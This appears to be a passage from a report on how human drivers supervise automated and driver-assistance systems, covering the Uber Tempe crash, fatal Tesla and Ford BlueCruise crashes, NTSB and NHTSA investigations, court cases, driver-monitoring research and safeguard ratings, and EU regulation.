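The NTSB called the test driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, much as Bainbridge had argued. Complacency is plausible for someone who had completed the route 73 times in automatic mode. But she chose to break a rule by streaming, and she started before the car entered a public road, so a gradual loss of attention during the drive can't be the whole explanation.

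### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then fitted the cars with a tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff.

The second operator had spent much of the time looking at a laptop, so we can't know whether they would have seen Herzberg, but they would very probably have noticed a colleague watching television. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

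Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. Cameras faced every operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, although it had 254 operators in Tempe alone.

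When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A camera system now monitored the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and inadequate protection against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross, noting that drugs may have impaired the pedestrian's judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state had let Uber test without applying for permission or explaining how it would keep its operators attentive.

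### Judging the driver and the car together

Koopman and Osyk treat the safety driver and the vehicle as one system, an approach that can be used to assess such a programme before anyone gets hurt. A developer can't justify a road test by showing only that the software is good or that its drivers have passed a course.

The developer also has to show that a person can manage the car's failures. A car that often drifts slowly out of its lane may be easier to supervise than one that drives faultlessly for weeks and then fails to brake.

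Uber could have measured its operators' attention from its own recordings. Even a skilled operator will react too late if they look away from the road for five seconds just as a hazard appears that leaves only two to four seconds to react. Once an operator had looked away seven times in under three minutes, for at least three seconds each time, Uber should have stopped letting that person drive alone.

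How well the operator responds also matters. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Hitting the parked car may still have been the better outcome, but a count of successful takeovers would not include the damage.

The failure in Tempe was also hard for a supervisor to catch. For more than four seconds, the car kept its speed and lane as if the road were clear, and its alert came too late to help. The operator would have had to judge from the road alone that the car was not going to brake. A cautious supervisor would have braked without waiting to see whether the car would, as Google had trained its drivers to do. Under Uber's procedures, by contrast, operators were to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent.

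### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In November the Maricopa County Attorney's Office was still deciding whether to charge the operator, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). In 2020 the office charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

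In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex system fails, a human operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator who absorbs the blame may protect the technology and its makers in a similar way.

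Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Vasquez had no say in how the software treated pedestrians, the limits on braking, or the decisions to disable Volvo's emergency system and remove the second operator. Each of these choices made the outcome depend more on her. She was still the only person prosecutors charged.

Elish's argument fits the test driver's control over the car in the last few seconds much less well. She could have stopped the car by braking, and she had been trained and paid to watch for people like Herzberg. The company had banned phones, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from viewing a television image. The argument is stronger for an operator who watches carefully and still can't understand or correct what the machine is doing. It would also be hard to justify testing unfinished software among pedestrians if the one person who could override it had no personal responsibility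 for doing so.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account, saying she had only been listening to the programme and was checking work messages on a company phone. If so, a work task had drawn her eyes from the road, which would shift more of the responsibility to Uber, though looking down for five seconds would still have been dangerous.

The test driver's responsibility for watching a screen does not reduce Uber's responsibility for designing a test in which one driver's distraction could lead to a death. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's fault.

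## Car owners as supervisors: crashes, investigations and court cases, 2015 to 2026

Uber could train its operators, film them and dismiss those who used their phones, but a carmaker doesn't have that control over its customers. In October 2015, Tesla released automatic steering as part of Autopilot, its driver-assistance package. Anyone who bought the car could then supervise it without training or a check of their driving record.

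A car owner has the same task as a safety driver but does it alone, whereas safety drivers in Google's first test cars shared the work with a colleague. The owner may also be tired, and often learns what a software update has changed by noticing that the car behaves differently.

There are also far more owners than test drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a count of 2023 models from manufacturers that represent 80% of the American fleet, in which 54% of the cars could steer along the middle of a lane. Together with adaptive cruise control, that makes a car Level 2. In a survey the report describes, owners of such cars from three manufacturers thought it safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12%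 to 52%, depending on the manufacturer, so the product seems to affect how owners understand their job.

### A lorry across the road in Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) was the board's first report on a fatal crash involving partial automation.

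According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and could not do so. It therefore neither warned the driver nor braked.

The driver had at least ten seconds to see the lorry and respond, during which the car covered about 330 metres. With two seconds to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 145 metres to stop. Even a supervisor who was slow to react could have prevented this crash, but the driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

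Tesla intended the automatic steering for roads without crossing traffic, but the software let the driver use it on this road. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car driver for inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also cited Tesla's design, which had let the driver remain inattentive for a long time and use the system on an unsuitable road. The board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to detect whether the driver was engaged.

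In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, this time in Delray Beach, and the Tesla's driver died (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

### A fault the driver already knew about

Walter Huang, a software engineer, used Autopilot on his commute through Mountain View, California. On 23 March 2018 his Tesla Model X steered out of its lane into the gore, the paved triangle between a motorway and an exit lane. It hit the barrier at the end of the gore at about 70 mph, and Huang died.

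GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the software lost the lane lines and began to follow other lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it was tracking the painted borders of the triangular gore, one of them with high confidence, and the car was nearly centred between them. The software had misidentified the gore as a lane, so it did not prompt the driver to take over. The collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency brake did not activate. With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph.

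The car began to leave its lane about six seconds before the impact. If Huang had needed two seconds to react, he would still have had about four to steer back. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reports that the car did not detect his hands on the wheel during those six seconds. The car had alerted him three times to hold the wheel during the nearly 19 minutes that Autopilot was on.

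Huang had reported that Autopilot steered towards this same place, and data from the car showed that he had corrected it on earlier trips, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). He therefore knew more about this fault than most test drivers would have, but that knowledge could help him only if he was watching the road. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

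NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) named both the steering error and Huang's failure to respond as the cause, and cited Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The board asked NHTSA to examine whether Autopilot had safety defects, to set standards for driver monitoring, and to extend its collision-avoidance tests to more kinds of obstacle. Tesla settled a lawsuit from Huang's family in April 2024 on undisclosed terms.

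### Ford's BlueCruise and stationary cars

Ford avoided some of the weaknesses that the NTSB criticised in Tesla's design. Its BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving only on motorways that Ford has approved, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. These safeguards did not prevent two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at 75 mph, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph where roadworks had lowered the limit to 45 mph, and both of their drivers died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

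Another vehicle had swerved around the stationary cars moments before each crash, so the Ford drivers may have had a clear view for only a few seconds, much less time than the driver in Williston had. Neither was ready to react even in that time. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station, and looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

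Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to react to a stationary car when travelling at high speed at night, so in practice avoiding a crash in those conditions depended on the driver alone.

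However, a sentence in the manual would probably not have prevented either crash. The board found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in these crashes or in the earlier Level 2 crashes it had investigated. It instead recommended changes to the product, including making BlueCruise limit speeding and work only with emergency braking switched on. The version that requires hands on the wheel worked at up to 113 mph.

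A Ford spokesperson noted that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the television station KTVZ. That finding is compatible with the board's criticism, because the cars worked as Ford had designed them, but the design relied on drivers to watch the road and these drivers were not watching.

### Two million cars and a software remedy

Unlike the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, NHTSA can order a recall. In August 2021 it began to investigate Autopilot after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for ten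 seconds or more.

These figures come from crashes and leave out the errors that drivers caught, so they can't show how often owners fail as supervisors. In many of the cases where owners did fail, as in the Williston crash, the driver had plenty of time to react but wasn't watching the road.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, almost all it had sold in the United States. A software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and a temporary ban on using it for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The NTSB had asked in 2017 for automatic steering to be confined to the roads it was designed for, but the update did not do this.

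NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after receiving the update, and the agency's first tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, whereas a company that tests cars can impose such a rule on its operators.

### Red lights, fog and a late decision

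Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than Autopilot. It stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and can drive a whole route. It is still a Level 2 system, so the owner has to judge the car's decisions as well as its steering.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD had reportedly broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (July 2026) counts more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries among these incidents, but reports no outcome of the investigation.

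A supervisor has little time to step in when a car fails to brake for a red light. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car needs about 67 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 29 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake gently at the usual point therefore has 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to start braking hard. Someone who needs two seconds to react will cross the line. A careful owner would have to brake before the software had clearly made a mistake, which would defeat much of the purpose of the product.

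In 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. It suspects that FSD may fail to detect when its cameras' view is too poor, or fail to warn the driver. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the agency escalated this investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars, in March 2026. The new stage can lead to a recall. Shepardson also reports that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB published its findings on the Ford crashes.

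### How a jury divided the fault

Most of these cases raise the legal question of how much blame belongs to a driver who wasn't watching and how much to the company that relied on that driver to watch. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that question for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that McGee was solely responsible, and McGee accepted that he was at fault.

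The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a system that drivers could use on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

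In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator. A civil jury can divide the fault, so it could hold the driver mostly responsible and still find the product defective. Elish's "moral crumple zone" therefore describes the law less completely than the Uber prosecution might suggest. But a jury verdict on one crash does not bind other courts, and the jury made the large punitive award because it disapproved of Tesla's conduct, not to measure the company's share in causing the crash.

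### A full press of the accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Tesla executive had given the same explanation in June and added that the pedal was still down after the crash.

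In Katy, the override worked and the car delivered the full power the driver demanded. The driver's input took priority over the automation, as it does under UN Regulation 171, but that input created the danger.

The steering could not have compensated. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right. At 70 mph, a car cornering at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, needs a bend with a radius of about 120 metres, which is wider than any residential street corner.

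A car could refuse such a command, which would probably prevent some crashes caused by pressing the wrong pedal. It would also prevent a driver from using full power to get out of a lorry's path. Active intelligent speed assistance, which the NTSB wants Ford to use with BlueCruise, is a compromise. It makes the pedal harder to press above the speed limit or caps the car's speed, taking some control from drivers to protect against their mistakes.

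The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined why the driver pressed the pedal. The police report noted that he was not drunk. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla. The data make it very unlikely that FSD chose the speed, but they don't settle whether Tesla is liable, since the driver in Key Largo had also overridden the speed control with his foot. They also don't show what the car was doing just before the driver pressed the pedal.

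### Cars that stood still in live lanes

In two other fatal crashes, both in October 2025, the Tesla was stationary. The role of driver assistance became public only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched police accounts with reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

On the evening of 6 October, a Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where the limit is 65 mph. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. Police did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* found that Tesla had reported the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver assistance status as "Verified Engaged". Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, described a similar case in Mesa, Arizona. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver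 assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, a pickup truck hit that Model 3 from behind just after 3 a.m. on 31 October.

Electrek suggests that the software may have caused the Florida stop by braking for an obstacle that did not exist, a problem known as phantom braking, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. The system may also have stopped the car as a safety measure, even though this left it in a very dangerous place. Many driver-assistance systems slow down or stop the car when a driver ignores every warning, and Ford's system brakes to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

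An alert driver could have overridden phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, so that explanation would raise the question of why the driver didn't, whereas a driver who had lost consciousness could not have intervened.

### What "engaged" leaves unknown

Tesla's public reports can't settle the matter, because the company redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts the same details in 99.9% of its crash reports as confidential business information.

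A Level 2 system can count as "engaged" in a crash even if the driver had switched it off well before the impact or was overriding it. Manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and a car at 65 mph covers almost 900 metres in that time.

A redacted entry for the Katy crash could be misleading. Without the description, it might show only that FSD was engaged, that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a residential street and that someone died. A reader could easily conclude that the software had run out of control. Electrek has found a similar redacted report of a fatal crash at 104 mph on a road that Tesla classed as a street. The driver may have been pressing the accelerator there too, but the public entry doesn't show whether they were.

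The same caution applies to two other fatal crashes that Lambert has matched to Tesla's reports. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Alabama in December 2025, in which a car left the road at 55 mph and hit two trees. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers one in New Jersey in August 2026, in which a car crossed the central reservation and hit an oncoming vehicle. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Police accounts of the Alabama and New Jersey crashes had not mentioned driver assistance. The matching has therefore revealed deaths that investigators might otherwise have treated as ordinary accidents, but it has not shown that the software caused them.

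Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers each reported fewer than ten. Tesla has many cars using such systems, and it also learns of most crashes automatically over its cars' data connections. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from its customer's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB therefore thinks that the database misses many crashes, and ranking manufacturers by these totals would make those that look hardest for crashes appear worse.

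### Whether driver assistance reduces crashes

Tesla's own figures suggest that Autopilot greatly reduces crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for American drivers overall.

Much of that gap could come from where people use the system. Suppose that crashes happen once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that driver assistance has no effect. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, but only 30% of the miles driven manually are, owners will crash about once every 1.5 million miles with it and once every 650,000 miles without it. The system would appear more than twice as safe as manual driving.

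Drivers also tend to switch the system off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. The comparison with other Americans is also unfair because Teslas are newer than the average car and have better crash protection and emergency braking. Even a fair figure would measure how safely the driver and the software perform together.

NHTSA drew too strong a conclusion from poor data in January 2017, when it reported that crash rates in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company added automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm, sued to obtain the data and found in 2019 that mileage was missing for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after the steering was added. That group was too small and unrepresentative to show that the steering caused crashes, but the data didn't support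 the reduction NHTSA had claimed either.

In the best independent study the NTSB cites, IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, IIHS found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. Emergency braking and collision warnings, by contrast, have reduced crashes in several studies.

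This design avoids the problem of motorway miles because it counts all the driving that each car does, but it could easily miss a modest effect. If owners used the system for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes in those miles, the total would fall by only about 5%. The cars also dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about FSD in 2026. A better test would compare the same cars on the same kinds of road with the system on and off, but manufacturers have mostly not published the detailed mileage records this requires.

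## Making sure the driver is watching: sensors, ratings and rules

Many of the drivers in these fatal crashes had several seconds to act but were not watching the road. Investigators, testers and regulators have therefore pushed carmakers to improve driver monitoring, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention.

### Torque, touch and cameras

The cheapest way to check that the driver is holding the wheel is with a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures how hard the driver is turning it. Cars with electric power steering need this sensor anyway. A relaxed hand that simply follows the wheel produces almost no torque, so the car may warn a driver who is holding it. A weight hung from one side of the rim can make the car register a hand on the wheel when there is none.

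Touch sensing does not require the driver to turn the steering wheel. Electrodes under the surface of the rim detect the small change in electrical capacitance when a hand comes close.

A camera near the instrument panel or the mirror films the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it also works at night. Software then estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are closed. Low sun can blind the camera, and some sunglasses hide the eyes.

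| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | A light grip, or a driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone |
| Touch | A hand on the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera | Direction of the head and eyes, closed eyelids | Whether the driver understands what is ahead |

Watching the road helps the driver notice a problem, while keeping hands on the wheel mainly helps them act sooner. In real driving with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, drivers took about 2.4 seconds to take over with both hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on it. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Before acting, the driver must also understand the problem and decide to intervene, and no sensor in the table measures either step.

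### How drivers learned the warning sequence

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how warnings escalated in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then monitored the driver only through steering torque. If the sensor detected no hands for a short while, the screen showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear the warning without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial on the steering wheel. If the driver did nothing, stronger visual and audible alarms followed. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, switched off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip, which engineers call a lockout.

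IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent this model for a month to 14 people who had never used such a system. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. The driver had at least one hand on the wheel during roughly half of the warnings. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

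Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, while first reminders rose by 26%. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) explains that drivers had learned the sequence and responded to it faster, but also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would have seen a large improvement even though drivers were paying less attention.

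The reminders changed drivers' behaviour, but only by training them to respond quickly when reminded. The study had only 14 drivers, so the percentages are uncertain, and it can't show whether many short lapses are more dangerous than a few long ones.

In a companion study, 29 volunteers each spent four weeks driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Volvo updated the attention reminders during the study, and the group that drove afterwards was still distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so its results can't isolate the update's effect.

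### Eyes on the obstacle

A camera that reliably kept drivers' eyes on the road would close many of these loopholes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) used a test track in Sweden to study whether that would be enough. A Volvo with nearly faultless automation followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

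In the first of three experiments, the researchers asked 30 drivers to supervise but gave them no reminders. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

The other 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away, and their car did not brake for the obstacle. The reminders kept most eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle. All 21 had looked towards it when it first came into view on a bend, 14 seconds before they reached it. Sixty of the 76 had taken a half-hour class explaining that the car would not detect objects in the road.

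Reminding drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to the number of crashes. Half of those 60 drivers also received these reminders, and 9 of these 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 whose reminders concerned only their eyes. Many drivers said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle and realised too late that it wouldn't. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at about 6 out of 7, compared with about 4 among those who avoided the obstacle.

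These drivers failed at understanding or deciding, the second and third of the five steps of a rescue. Attention still mattered more than the main result suggests. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the last experiment, 6 had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash.

The 28% can't be used as an estimate for real roads, because all the drivers worked for Volvo, the track had no other traffic, and some drivers thought that hitting the target would be harmless. The study also can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the group without reminders had a car that braked. It does show that a driver who looks attentive can fail to act, so gaze doesn't prove good supervision.

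### What MIT saw on real roads

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT got a much more favourable result in 2019. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they filmed people driving Teslas in ordinary traffic and examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. They classed 8,729 of these as "tricky situations" and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in about 90% of cases.

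The sample probably favoured careful drivers. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* notes that MIT screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars, and recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums for enthusiasts. All of them knew that cameras were filming them, although knowing this did not stop Google's volunteers from using their phones.

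A more serious problem is that the study looked at occasions when drivers took over, and those drivers had, by definition, noticed something. The study could easily have left out cases where a driver missed an error but was lucky, because these would not have caused a disengagement. California's disengagement reports have the same weakness.

The absence of crashes in the data doesn't mean much either. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, or about 112,500 miles. At Tesla's own later figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, one would expect about 0.02 crashes in that distance.

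The two studies are less contradictory than they look. MIT's drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, so they had regular evidence that the car needed them. Fridman's team suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep drivers vigilant. Victor's drivers mostly saw half an hour of faultless driving before the obstacle appeared. Koopman's valley of degraded supervision would predict this difference in results, although differences between the drivers and the roads could also explain part of it.

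Later work at MIT found that attention did change. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* reports longer glances away from the road with Autopilot on, based on 290 occasions when drivers switched it off in non-critical situations. According to ScienceAlert, 22% of off-road glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot, compared with 4% without it. Most off-road glances with Autopilot on were at the large central screen. Drivers may have chosen quiet moments to look away, which would fit the earlier result, but a hazard can still appear during a two-second glance.

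### Fourteen systems and no good rating

IIHS began rating the safeguards of driver-assistance systems in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes the tests. Engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face, look down or take their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also hold a phone-sized foam block. The system should refuse to switch on, or warn the driver if it is already on. None of the 14 systems rated passed all these tests.

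IIHS also sets time limits for escalating the warnings. Within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, the car should give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a visual alert. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down. By 35 seconds, when a car travelling at 100 km/h would have covered almost a kilometre, it must be slowing down regardless of which warnings it has given. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the assistance system for the rest of the trip.

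IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* gives the grades for each part of the test. These are seven of the 14 systems:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
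| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

The other seven were all rated poor overall. Tesla's grades are for software that predates the Autopilot recall of December 2023, and IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings between May and October 2026. The table is therefore an unreliable guide to current cars.

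IIHS gave Ford's two systems its best grade for driver monitoring, yet BlueCruise was on in both of the fatal Ford crashes of 2024. In San Antonio, the driver looked away for nearly all of the last five seconds before the crash. A system can earn full marks for its reminders without alerting the driver in that time, because IIHS allows up to 10 seconds before the first warning. BlueCruise did badly in other parts of the rating, including whether drivers could use it with safety features switched off.

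Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests new cars for consumers, also grades assisted driving systems, and it gives a car no more credit for its driving ability than for keeping the driver engaged. In 2020 a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement, so only 36 of its 87 assistance points counted. This limit makes sense if more capable systems need stronger safeguards to keep the driver attentive. Euro NCAP's main star rating also gives points for driver monitoring, which since 2026 have been part of a section on safe driving.

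### What the rules now require

UN Regulation 79 required the car to check whether the driver was holding the wheel. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires it to monitor the driver's eyes as well. If the driver stays disengaged, the car must make its warnings more urgent and, if there is still no response, bring itself to a stop. The manufacturer must also prevent a driver who repeatedly fails to stay engaged from using the system again on that trip.

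Later amendments to the regulation allowed hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, at first on motorways. In hands-free driving, the car relies on the camera to monitor the driver. If that monitoring fails, a car that starts a lane change itself will carry on even if the driver isn't watching, whereas VaMP waited for the driver's approval. IIHS is stricter and requires the driver to start or confirm every lane change for a good rating.

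A separate European Union rule covers all driving, with or without assistance. Larkin (2026), in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles*, reports that every new car, lorry and bus sold in the EU has needed a distraction warning system since 7 July 2026. Monitoring steering alone generally doesn't meet the requirement, so manufacturers typically track the driver's head and eyes. Smart Eye, a Swedish supplier of the technology, expects the rule to save lives, but it also has a commercial interest in the market, which it estimates at 15 million vehicles a year.

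Under the detailed EU rules, the car must warn a driver who keeps looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, so this warning could have come too late for someone who looked down just as she came into view. But it would have interrupted several of the operator's earlier glances.

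### The vote on Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does not fully comply with Regulation 171, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, gave it provisional approval on 10 April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. That article allows new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if the manufacturer shows it to be at least as safe. The approval applied only in the Netherlands until other countries chose to recognise it, and 12 EU states now accept the system.

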